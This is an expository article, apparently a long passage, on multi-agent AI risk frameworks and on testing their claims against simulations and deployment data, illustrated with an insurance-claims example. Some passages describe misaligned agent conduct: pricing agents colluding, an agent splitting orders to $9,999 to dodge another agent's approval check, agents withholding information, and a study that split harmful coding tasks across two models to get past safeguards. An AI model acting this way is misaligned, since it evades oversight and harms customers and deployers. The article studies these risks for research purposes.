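# Testing theories of multi-agent AI risk against data from deployed systems

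## Multi-agent systems and the frameworks that describe their risks

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with limited human involvement. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that gives the model tools and a memory. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The agent works in a loop in which the model produces a plan, the software runs a search or edits a file, and the result goes back to the model before the next step. In a workflow, by contrast, a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. Many products fall between the two.

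A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another. For example, an insurer might use one to handle household claims. A policyholder reports that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen, and uploads photographs, a plumber's invoice and a builder's quote. One agent, the orchestrator, hands parts of the claim to specialists. A coverage agent reads the policy, a cost agent estimates the repair, and a fraud agent compares the claim with earlier ones. The orchestrator collects their answers and either proposes a payment or passes the file to a human adjuster. The specialists usually see little beyond their own part. If the orchestrator doesn't tell the cost agent that the policy excludes the floor, the payment will be wrong even if the cost agent does its job perfectly.

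Researchers study groups of agents as a separate subject because of errors of this kind. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) state the central claim in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". A risk framework tries to develop that claim into a structured account of how multi-agent systems fail and what makes failure more likely. Its basic unit is the failure mode, a specific way a system can fail. A risk combines a failure mode with an estimate of how probable the failure is and how much harm it would do.

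### Who controls the agents, and who runs them

In the claims example, one company controls every agent. It picks the models, writes the instructions and decides what each agent may read or change. Reid and colleagues call this a governed environment. The setting becomes open if the insurer's orchestrator has to agree a price with the building firm's agent, while the policyholder's own assistant presses for a larger settlement. No single party then controls or oversees all the agents, they may lack a common protocol, and their owners want different things. Open settings range from business partnerships to markets in which competitors' agents set prices against each other. One deployment can include both kinds of setting, since the same orchestrator may deal with in-house specialists and with outside agents.

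It also matters who runs the agents and why. A production system is in regular use by an organisation or its customers. The claims system becomes one when it starts handling real claims. A developer is a company that builds the underlying model, and an internal run is the developer's own training, testing or in-house use of agents. The insurer is a deployer because it uses another company's model. If a developer's engineers use coding agents every day, that use still counts as internal runs.

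A developer's tests and the insurer's product may use the same model, but the circumstances can differ in almost every other respect. The developer may test the model before its safeguards are complete, on tasks chosen because they strain it. The insurer runs a finished product on many claims for damaged kitchens. How often a failure occurs in one of these settings is, by itself, weak evidence of how often it occurs in the other.

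### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published the broader framework in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a technical report by Hammond, Chan and 42 others. The framework sorts failures into three modes, based on whether the agents are supposed to cooperate and how far their objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to fit their actions together. The coverage agent and the cost agent both serve the insurer, but if each leaves the plumber's invoice to the other, nobody checks it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian rule of pulling to the left, then put both on the same simulated road. The two copies blocked the ambulance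 in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers trained the conflict into the models, the result shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it would. They also warn that the set-up may not reflect real driving.

In this framework, conflict means any outcome, among agents whose objectives partly differ, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, so that at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Examples include an overfished lake and a lawsuit that both the insurer and the builder would have preferred to avoid. The main laboratory evidence is GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing ground, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024, even the most advanced sustained the shared resource in only 54 per cent of cases.

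Collusion is cooperation between AI systems that is unwanted, usually because it harms a third party. It would occur if rival insurers' pricing agents kept premiums high together, or if the fraud agent habitually approved whatever the cost agent produced. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a pricing algorithm can learn by trial and error that not undercutting rivals is more profitable. Field data support this part of the framework. Adaptive pricing software spread among German petrol stations from 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets overall and by 28 per cent in markets with two stations. However, the collusion is inferred from the margins, and the software was far simpler than a language-model agent.

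The seven risk factors are conditions that can cause any of these failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals. One is information asymmetry, where agents have different knowledge relevant to a joint decision. For example, the builder's agent knows what the repair will cost and the insurer's agent does not. More capable models alone will not solve this, because the agent with the information often benefits from withholding it.

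Network effects arise from how agents are connected, which can let a small change in one place alter the behaviour of the whole group. To illustrate them, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. An insurance claim file summarised eight times in succession might lose accuracy in the same way, although an insurer would normally keep the original documents attached.

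Selection pressures are the forces in training and in the market that determine which agent traits persist. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had models play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90 per cent among Claude agents, declined from near 70 per cent among GPT-4 agents, and often dropped below 60 per cent among Gemini agents. The models are long out of date, but the result suggests that the choice of model can matter as much as the rules of the game.

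Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another and their adjustments reinforce each other. The usual example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes amid a burst of automated trading. It is an imperfect example because later studies concluded that the trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

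The commitment and trust factor includes opposite risks. Agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would have benefited everyone. Agents that can bind themselves can also make believable threats, and may carry them out by mistake. An example of such a binding threat is the Soviet Perimeter system, which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one.

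Emergent agency refers to goals or capabilities that a group has but none of its individual members has. In one hypothetical example, moderation bots on a social network together shift users' political views, even though each bot only filters posts or raises engagement. The source paper calls discussion of emergent agency "quite speculative".

Multi-agent security, the last factor, concerns attacks that become possible because there are many agents. Jones and colleagues (2024) divided harmful programming tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with fewer safeguards. Together, the models succeeded in generating vulnerable code 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone.

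Thirteen case studies provide most of the empirical evidence. Seven report other researchers' simulations and laboratory experiments. Three are experiments that Hammond and colleagues ran themselves because they found no suitable event or published result. The remaining three are real-world cases: the German petrol stations, the flash crash, and a case on automated weapons that pairs Perimeter with an American missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft in 2003. None of these three involved a language-model agent. Emergent agency is the only factor without its own case study. The closest thing to a field report on recent AI agents is a footnote about bots that were meant to enliven discussion in an online forum but ended up talking to each other and pushing the human participants aside.

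The rest of the support is theoretical. The account of incentives comes from game theory, and much of the remainder draws on the study of complex networks, evolutionary biology, and analogies to firms, power grids and termite colonies. The paper acknowledges that most of the risks "have not yet emerged".

The scope of "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" also affects what can be tested. The paper leaves out every risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, concentrates on highly autonomous agents, and almost entirely neglects the benefits of multi-agent systems. It describes its seven risk factors as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. That is sensible in a first survey of a field, but it makes the list hard to refute, because one incident can count under several factors and an incident that fits none of them does not contradict the framework.

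### Six failure modes inside one organisation

Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations that plan to run several agents and want to know what could go wrong. Gradient Institute published their work in July 2025 with support from the Australian government. Reid and colleagues assume that the organisation controls all the agents, and they describe six failure modes that can still occur. The right-hand column of the table applies each one to the burst pipe.

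| Failure mode | Mechanism | In the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent makes an unpredictable error and the agents after it accept the error as fact | The cost agent reads a quote of 4,200 as 42,000, and the orchestrator proposes to pay it |
| Inter-agent communication failures | A message loses information, or means one thing to its sender and another to its receiver | The coverage agent reports the damage as "covered", meaning the pipe; the orchestrator includes the floor |
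| Monoculture collapse | Agents with the same or similar underlying models share blind spots and fail together | A new type of forged invoice gets past the cost agent and the fraud agent alike |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors until the group agrees | The fraud agent drops a sound suspicion after two other agents call the claim genuine |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do | The cost agent leaves out a doubt about the invoice, on the assumption that the fraud agent has seen it |
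| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents with separate targets each do well by their own measure and damage the whole | One agent has a target for speed and splits claims to avoid the checks of another, whose target is savings |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias may look identical in a record of the agents' work, because both can end in confident agreement on something false. Agents with the same underlying model can fail alike without exchanging messages, but conformity requires them to see one another's answers or votes. An investigator could therefore tell the two apart by giving each agent the same file in isolation. In psychology, "theory of mind" means the ability to model what others know and want. Reid and colleagues caution that such terms describe the agents' outputs and imply nothing about human-like cognition.

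The framework also links failures to how an organisation connects its agents. In a claims system with a central orchestrator, the main risks are cascades, communication failures and monoculture. Conformity bias and deficient theory of mind become more serious in a "collaborative swarm", where agents discuss a shared problem without a leader. Mixed motives matter most among permanent departmental agents with separate jobs. This is one of the more testable parts of the framework, because it predicts that different arrangements should lead to different failures.

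This framework offers less evidence from real events than the Cooperative AI Foundation's does. It illustrates each failure mode with an invented scenario. In the one for mixed motives, a retailer's stock agent tries to keep shelves full, while its cash-flow agent tries to limit the money tied up in goods. When the cash-flow agent starts to require approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The scenario is plausible and resembles behaviour familiar in large companies. The framework also draws on published experiments on language models, alone and in groups. Estornell and Liu (2024) found that when similar models debate a question, they can settle on the majority view, so that repetition strengthens a misconception they share. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily, supports the account of conformity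 bias. The framework also relies on the view that agents often fail in the same ways as human teams. The chapter on the six modes gives no measured rate for any of them in a production system.

The framework also excludes open and adversarial settings, and treats the people who work alongside the agents as secondary. It does not estimate how severe a failure would be, on the grounds that severity depends on the deployment.

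The framework's most consequential choice is to stress the limits of agents' capabilities over any capacity for deception. Reid and colleagues justify this by their judgement that, in mid-2025, most risks to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough and few from agents that manipulated people skilfully. They give no figures for this, and the agent incidents of 2026 are directly relevant to it. They treat deception as a peripheral risk, something that agents with separate targets may resort to, for instance by withholding information. The framework is therefore mainly concerned with failures such as a fraud agent overlooking a forged invoice, and an agent that spots the forgery and conceals it is a marginal case.

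### From framework to evidence

The two frameworks use different terms for some of the same risks. Reid and colleagues combine miscoordination, conflict and collusion into a single failure mode, mixed motives, and cite the earlier framework when they describe it. Their cascades and monocultures correspond to the spreading errors and correlated failures that Hammond and colleagues place under network effects.

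Both also contain much the same forecast. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models become better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because those problems come from the agents' goals rather than from a lack of skill. Reid and colleagues likewise expect the dangers of mixed motives to grow as agents become better at achieving their individual objectives. If this is right, a company that kept good records through several generations of models should see fewer coordination failures over time, and a larger share of failures in which every agent did what its own objective rewarded.

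Neither group says it has shown this. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments, and Reid and colleagues list several kinds of validity that an assessment needs before anyone relies on it. Experiments have shown that many of these failures are possible, and the evidence from German petrol stations suggests that at least one has already cost people money, in much simpler software. Researchers still need to work out how to test which of these predictions hold in real use for the agents that now handle claims, write code and answer customers.

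## What would count as a test of a risk framework

Nobody can test a risk framework as a whole, because it combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. When Reid and colleagues describe monoculture collapse, they imply that agents with the same model sometimes fail together and that the shared model is the reason. Listing it among six key failure modes also implies that it happens often enough to matter and that the other five cover much of what remains. A single incident could establish that agents with the same model sometimes fail together, but it would provide almost no evidence about the other claims.

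### Existence, completeness, cause and rate

An existence claim is a claim that a failure mode occurs at least once. One well-documented case is enough to support it if the record shows the mechanism as well as the bad outcome. For example, if an insurer's agents overpay an insurance claim, an investigator who suspects a communication failure needs the message that the coverage agent sent and some evidence that the orchestrator misread it.

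Evidence against an existence claim is much harder to find. Suppose a company checks 3,000 handoffs between agents and finds no misread message. By the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases), the true rate is probably below one in a thousand, but it could still be above zero. That bound also assumes that the check would have caught any failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that about 75 per cent of failures were silent, meaning that the system raised no error and returned a plausible answer that manual inspection showed to be unusable. A company that counts only crashes would miss most failures of this kind. Reid and colleagues warn against treating a lack of evidence for failures as evidence that there are none, and they recommend deliberately provoking rare failures instead of repeating ordinary runs and waiting for them to occur.

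A completeness claim is the claim that a list contains all, or nearly all, of the failures that matter. Neither of the two main frameworks is presented as exhaustive, but an organisation that uses one as a checklist treats it as complete. To test the claim, researchers can collect failures without consulting the list and then count how many are on it.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested the lists that two teams in English hospitals had made of what could go wrong with two antibiotics. It compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant reports, 13 described failures that the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they had missed concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

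Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found a similar gap at a British radiotherapy centre, where 13 of 38 reported incidents matched none of the 36 listed failure modes. However, nine of those 13 were delays or problems with appointment times, and the team could fairly reply that it had been thinking about errors in treatment. Anyone who claims that a list of failure modes is complete needs to define failure before opening the incident reports, so that a recurring failure missing from the list counts against the claim.

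A causal claim holds that some factor makes failures more frequent. Changing the factor and leaving everything else alone gives better evidence for this than finding the factor in systems that failed. Agents in almost every multi-agent system have different information, so information asymmetry will be present in almost every failure, whether or not it contributed. To test whether it causes wrong payments, the insurer could give its cost agent the full policy in a random half of claims. Fewer wrong payments in that half would support the causal claim. Equal error rates in the two halves of a large enough sample would count against it, at least for this system.

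A rate claim is about how often failures occur, so it needs a denominator, which is the number of runs or interactions in which the failure could have happened. Ten misread messages would be alarming if there were a hundred handoffs but trivial if there were ten million. If a framework forecasts at most one failure per thousand handoffs, a careful count of twenty per thousand would count as evidence against it.

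The hospital study also shows how easily people get failure rates wrong, or at least disagree about them. The teams expected most of the failures on their lists to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between the teams' probability scores and the number of reports. The teams may still be right, because hospital staff don't report every incident. Without an independent check on how much goes unreported, neither the scores nor the report counts establish the true rate.

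### When every event fits

In the insurance example, the ambiguous word "covered" led the insurer to pay for a kitchen floor its policy excludes. Reid and colleagues' list would class this as a communication failure. It could also be deficient theory of mind, since the coverage agent misjudged what the orchestrator knew, or a cascading failure, since later agents accepted the mistake as fact. Information asymmetry and network effects, from Hammond and colleagues' framework, could apply too. An investigator could have found a label just as easily if the payment had been too small, or if the agents had argued for an hour and paid nothing.

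An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If an investigator could have filed any outcome under one of the framework's headings, a fit was certain and gives no reason to prefer that framework to another, or to none. The hospital lists were specific enough that a report could have fallen outside them, so the 13 matches provide some information.

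Broad categories also make it hard to tell whether a list is incomplete. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes homogenization as a distinct failure mode that emerges when agents interact, and reports correlated errors, persistent influence and converging preferences. This might be a gap in Reid and colleagues' list, but one could also classify the correlated errors as monoculture collapse and the rest as conformity bias. Settling the question requires definitions that specify what each category excludes. Testing each agent in isolation already provides such a boundary between monoculture collapse and conformity bias.

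People can also stretch a framework by revising it after the fact. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes after reading the incident reports. This was sensible for patient safety, but the longer list was bound to fit those incidents better, so only later incidents could test it.

Researchers should write down their predictions before seeing the data, even when they are acting in good faith. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices a researcher can make, including the model, the wording of the prompts, the sampling settings and which results to report, and warns that people can unintentionally search through the combinations until they get the result they want. Field data add more choices, such as which weeks of logs to include, where one interaction ends and the next begins, and whether an error that the agents later corrected counts as a failure.

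Preregistration means committing to a hypothesis and an analysis in a dated document before running the test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a strict version to reduce p-hacking, which is trying analyses until one looks statistically significant. Researchers commit to their analysis before the model they will use for the confirmatory test exists. They specify the prompts and sampling settings, the rules for discarding unusable outputs, a formula for the outcome, and the rule for choosing the model.

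Researchers could do something similar for deployed agents by developing their categories on this year's logs and then registering predictions about the logs that the next model version will produce. Because those logs don't exist yet, the categories can't have been fitted to them. The registration should also state which result would count as failure, since almost any result can be read as consistent with a vague prediction, even one registered in advance.

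### Four kinds of validity

A precise prediction can still fail as a test if researchers measure the wrong thing. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem using terms from psychological testing, which Reid and colleagues apply to multi-agent systems. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a measurement. It applies to the claims drawn from a test, so one test can support a narrow claim and give no support to a broad one. For example, a simulation in which agents misread each other's messages is good evidence that they can do so, but weak evidence of how often they do it at an insurance company.

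Salaudeen and colleagues also distinguish a criterion from a construct. A criterion is something researchers can observe directly, such as the number of forged invoices that two reviewing agents both approved. A construct is an abstract property, such as trustworthiness or good coordination, that they have to infer from indicators. The examples in the table come from Reid and colleagues.

| Kind of validity | Question | Multi-agent example |
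|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the assessment cover all the relevant cases? | A simulation of coordination failures should vary the time pressure, the limits on communication and what each agent knows |
| Criterion | Does the result agree with a validated standard, or predict the real outcome? | Progress on basic coding tasks may or may not predict success on the harder tasks that agents meet in deployment |
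| Construct | Does the assessment measure the property it is meant to measure? | A count of messages that express agreement may say little about whether the agents coordinated well |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | An agent that is greedy in a simple two-player game may behave differently in a complex negotiation over resources |

Both groups add consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on a test's result. If a benchmark omits the most important failure and a company deploys its agents because of a good score, the test has done harm.

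Salaudeen and colleagues regard content and external validity as the main concerns for a claim about a criterion that researchers measure directly. Claims about constructs, such as monoculture, need more than this. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring monoculture by the similarity of agents' answers, but they point out that two agents can express the same idea in different words and so look more diverse than they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families may also overstate a system's diversity, and that a measure of diversity needs checking against actual failures. For some questions, it is simpler to count the failures directly than to use diversity as a proxy.

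### Do agents with the same model fail together?

Suppose the insurer has two agents review every claim for errors, and each misses 10 per cent of them. The usual argument for a second reviewer is that, if their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same error is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

If the misses are correlated, the second reviewer is worth less. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on making agent systems more reliable, defines the correlation ρ between two agents that each have an error rate of p as

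ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is the rate of joint misses minus the rate that independence would produce. The denominator scales the result so that two agents which always miss together have a correlation of 1. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. In 10,000 cases, the two reviewers would jointly miss 550 errors instead of 100. Each reviewer still misses 1,000 errors, but when one misses an error, the other now misses it 55 per cent of the time.

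The 10,000 cases all contain an error, so if only one claim in twenty has one, the insurer has to process 200,000 claims to get them. In a sample of 100 such cases, one hypothesis predicts about one joint miss and the other about five or six, a difference that chance could easily hide. Researchers also need to count joint misses separately for each error. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) makes this point about three agents that vote on a set of codes. If one agent omits one code and another omits a different one, each code still gets two votes and the result is correct. Similarly, if two reviewers each overlook a different error in a file, together they have still caught both.

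Now suppose the insurer's logs do show 550 joint misses, and both reviewers use the same model. The shared model isn't necessarily the cause, because some errors are hard to spot. Suppose 80 per cent of the cases are easy and each agent misses 2.5 per cent of them, while the other 20 per cent are hard and each agent misses 40 per cent. The overall miss rate is still 10 per cent. Even if the agents are completely different, so that their misses are independent within each group, they will both miss about 5 of the easy cases and 320 of the hard ones. That makes 325 joint misses without a shared model, more than three times the 100 expected from multiplying the two overall miss rates.

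*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Shared training data could explain this, but so could a misleading question or a mistake in the answer key. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of shared errors alone.

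A fair test therefore compares same-model pairs with mixed-model pairs on the same cases. If the same-model pair jointly misses 550 errors and the mixed pair 325, the extra 225 are evidence that sharing a model matters. If both pairs jointly miss 550, the claim about shared models has failed, even though 550 is far above 100. *The Six Sigma Agent* recommends combining models from different families to reduce correlated errors. Following that advice would prevent 225 joint misses in the first scenario and none in the second.

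The pairs also need to match in other ways. Agents on different models often share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* notes. Comparison with a mixed pair therefore shows only what the shared model adds, not the effect of everything else the agents have in common. The pairs also need to be similarly accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, were more likely to agree when both were wrong, but also that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Swapping in a weaker model could therefore reduce the correlation because the model is less accurate, rather than because it is different.

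The closest thing to this test so far is an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers. They ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, in which one agent passed its work to another. Ordinary code scored the results, so no model judge could introduce errors. The first agent always used the same fairly small model from Mistral. The second used that model, a smaller Mistral model, or one from Google. The researchers stated in advance which results would refute them, including no correlation in a same-model pair and a correlation that failed to fall when the second agent used another vendor's model.

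In the same-model pairs, both agents failed on 36.3 per cent of tasks, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent. In the pairs from different vendors, the published counts show that both agents failed on 33.1 per cent of tasks, compared with an expected rate of about 14 per cent. Most of the excess in joint failures was therefore also present in pairs without a shared model, so the same-model result supports the claim less strongly than it appears to when taken alone.

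Sharing a model did make a difference. In same-model pairs, the odds that one agent failed were nearly 800 times higher when the other had failed, compared with just over 100 times higher in pairs from different vendors. Part of that association could come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's input worse. However, same-model pairs also had more strongly associated failures in two other arrangements, where the agents never saw each other's work. The claim passed a test that could have refuted it. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that a further prediction, that changing the vendor would help more than changing the model alone, did not hold up.

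This is good evidence that a shared model can raise joint failures, but weaker evidence of how much it raises them. Each condition drew its own tasks from the same generator, so the pairs didn't face identical cases. The smaller Mistral model was also less capable, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a worse one. The failure rates won't carry over to stronger models, since Grok 4.5 failed on under 2 per cent of tasks when the researchers put it in the first position.

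An insurer could run a better version of this test on live claims by giving the same files to a pair of agents that share a model and a pair that uses different models, without letting any agent see another's answers. People would also need to audit a random sample of the claims that both agents in a pair approved. The insurer's own alerts would miss the joint errors the test is meant to count, because an error draws attention when the agents disagree, but a claim that both wrongly approve goes through with no failure recorded in the log.

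### What a taxonomy can do without predictions

Some taxonomies make no predictions, and their defenders can reasonably say they were never meant to. A list of failure modes helps people know where to look. An engineer who has read about communication failures will keep a record of the messages between agents as well as the final payment, and without those messages nobody could investigate such a failure. A shared list also lets different organisations describe incidents in the same terms, so that they can agree on what to count before anyone calculates a rate.

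The radiotherapy centre's experience shows that this has some value. Seven staff spent a total of about 30 hours on their list, and 25 of the 38 incidents reported over two years matched an entry on it. Staff could place those 25 at particular steps of the treatment process and use the other 13 to find gaps in the list.

This defence justifies using a taxonomy, but not citing one as evidence that the failures it lists are common or that those it leaves out are rare. Because attention is limited, listing some failures draws attention away from others, as happened with the hospital teams that forgot about omitted doses.

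Researchers can also test whether a taxonomy is useful. They can have two people sort the same incident reports separately and check whether they choose the same categories. If they don't, category totals from different companies mean little. Researchers can also give the taxonomy to half of a group of reviewers and check whether that half finds more failures in the same logs. A taxonomy that did well on both tests would be worth including on incident forms even if it didn't predict how often failures occur.

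## Why simulations are not enough, and what field data cannot do

An insurer can use simulations to learn a lot about its AI claims agents before they handle real claims. The agents run with the same models, prompts and tools they will have in deployment, but in an invented environment. Researchers can replay the same morning of claims 500 times, cut the link between two agents, or insert a forged invoice without anyone losing money. Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment, and people who argue for field data have no reason to disagree. The dispute is about how much researchers can infer from a simulated failure rate about the rate in real use.

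### The argument for checking simulations against real use

An agent's decisions depend on earlier messages, changes in the environment and the growing record of the task, so it may behave quite differently after several rounds than it did at the start. Suppose the orchestrator has overruled the fraud agent's last ten suspicions, and those exchanges are still in the fraud agent's memory. The fraud agent may now let through a forgery that it would have flagged earlier. A test that shows one file to an agent with no history can't reveal this. A simulation can, but only for the kinds of history that its designers thought to generate.

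Small details of configuration matter too. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect means testing a different agent. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues rewrote the role descriptions in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, and improved task success by 9.4 per cent with the same model and user request. Even a fixed design can produce different teams. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports that agent teams that adapt their own structure can settle into different patterns of collaboration because of their training data and chance.

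Simulations simplify both the history and the configuration. Reid and colleagues list five simplifications that make testing feasible but can create blind spots. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the insurer.

| Simplification | What it can hide | In a simulated claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one agent alone | Failures that only a group produces | The fraud agent does well, but nobody sees that the cost agent misses the same forgeries |
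| Offering few actions and tools | Poor choices about when and how to use a tool | The simulated agent can only approve or refer a claim; the real one can also email the builder |
| Using game-like scenarios | The complexity of real coordination | Agents share an imaginary budget fairly, then compete over a real one |
| Running for a short time | Behaviour that develops as agents adapt to each other | The test stops after 50 claims, before the agents have much history together |
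| Tidying the inputs | Trouble with messy information | Invoices arrive as typed fields, never as creased photographs |

A more realistic simulation removes some of these problems but creates another. As a simulated insurer becomes more elaborate, it may look more like insurance companies in general but become harder to match to any particular one.

If these premises are right, a failure rate from a simulation describes only that simulation, and researchers can't know how far it is from the real rate until they compare it with data from real use. The real rate could be lower, because testers often choose difficult cases and a live system may have human adjusters who catch mistakes. If simulations had a long record of predicting real failure rates, there would be less reason to check each new one, but researchers would need field data to build that record.

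### The safety factor

Reid and colleagues propose a rule for the meantime. If a failure occurs at rate p in simulation, multiply p by a safety factor n to estimate the rate in deployment:

deployment rate ≈ p × n.

They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment, and a larger one for a model of something complex.

Suppose the agents pay the wrong amount in 0.2 per cent of simulated claims, and the insurer expects 100,000 real claims a year. If the error rate in deployment is 2 times the simulated rate, the agents will make 400 wrong payments a year. If it is 5 times the simulated rate, they will make 1,000, and if it is 50 times, 10,000. The insurer might accept 400 wrong payments but cancel the project over 10,000. It can't work out the right multiple from the simulation, because the multiple depends on the error rate in deployment, which is unknown.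 More simulated runs would make the simulated rate more precise but provide no information about the multiple. The advice to use a smaller multiple for a well-validated simulation doesn't avoid the problem, since validating a simulation means comparing it with real outcomes.

A pilot on real claims could supply an estimate. If the agents got 3 payments wrong in 300 claims, the observed rate would be 1 per cent and n would be 5. But with so few failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, so n could be from 1 to 15. With 100 wrong payments in 10,000 claims, the interval for n would narrow to between about 4 and 6. Even this estimate might be too low, because people usually watch a pilot closely, and Reid and colleagues point out that this can mask coordination problems that emerge once people watch less closely. The estimate would also apply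 only to this system, and the insurer might need a new one after changing the model.

Multiplication fails altogether when the simulation produces no failures, because zero times any factor is still zero.

### MAST and its benchmark transcripts

Cemri and colleagues have done the most detailed controlled work on how agent teams fail. They built a list of 14 failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from an initial 150 transcripts, then used it to label 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks for running several agents together.

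The initial transcripts came from five of the frameworks and averaged over 15,000 lines each. Six experts read them and wrote down failures without a preset list. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Labelling the full set by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers gave the definitions and some examples to a model judge, OpenAI's o1. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77.

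The 14 failure modes fall into three groups. System design issues accounted for about 44 per cent of the failures the judge recorded, misalignment between agents for 32 per cent, and poor checking of the work for 24 per cent. The most common mode was needless repetition of steps, at 15.7 per cent. An agent withholding important information from another made up only 0.85 per cent. These are shares of all recorded failures, so they don't show what share of runs contained each mode.

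The list is better grounded in evidence than the two main risk frameworks because it came from transcripts of language-model agents. But those agents were working on benchmarks, where they wrote small programs such as a chess game, solved mathematics problems and answered test questions. Nobody needed the results, and no customer changed a request halfway through. The seven systems failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks, but those rates depend on how hard the benchmarks were and on models that are now several generations old.

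Other writers already present these test results as failure rates in production. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) opens by stating that such systems "fail in production at rates between 41% and 87%", citing Cemri and colleagues. An insurer would switch off its agents within days if they paid the wrong amount on 41 per cent of claims. Companies choose which systems to keep, so failure rates among the systems they keep should be lower than on tests that researchers chose because they were hard.

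The MAST categories may not transfer completely either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to a different set of agent transcripts. With one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the study found repeated steps in 71 per cent of failed runs but also in 59 per cent of successful ones, so a company that searched its logs for repeated steps would also find many successful runs. Incorrect checking was a better sign of failure, appearing in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones.

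MAST is also based on agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that have different owners and keep their information private. Some MAST failure modes don't occur among these agents, including step repetition, the most common mode in the original data. Other failures occur that have no counterpart in MAST. A list derived from teams inside one system will therefore have gaps when applied to agents with different owners, such as an insurer's agent negotiating with a builder's.

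Reid and colleagues advise recalibrating a model judge against human annotators whenever the tasks, the connections between agents or the underlying models change. *MAESTRO* found that different judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when they had the same inputs and definitions. The kappa of 0.77 therefore does not guarantee that o1 would label an insurer's logs correctly.

### Simulated markets and simulated towns

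Some simulations reproduce a whole environment. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which every customer and every business has an agent. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has outdoor seating. It searches, exchanges messages with restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

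They measured how well each customer did with the formula

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. If that average is $20, a suitable meal at $18 gives a utility of 40 − 18 = 22, and an unsuitable one at the same price gives 0 − 18 = −18.

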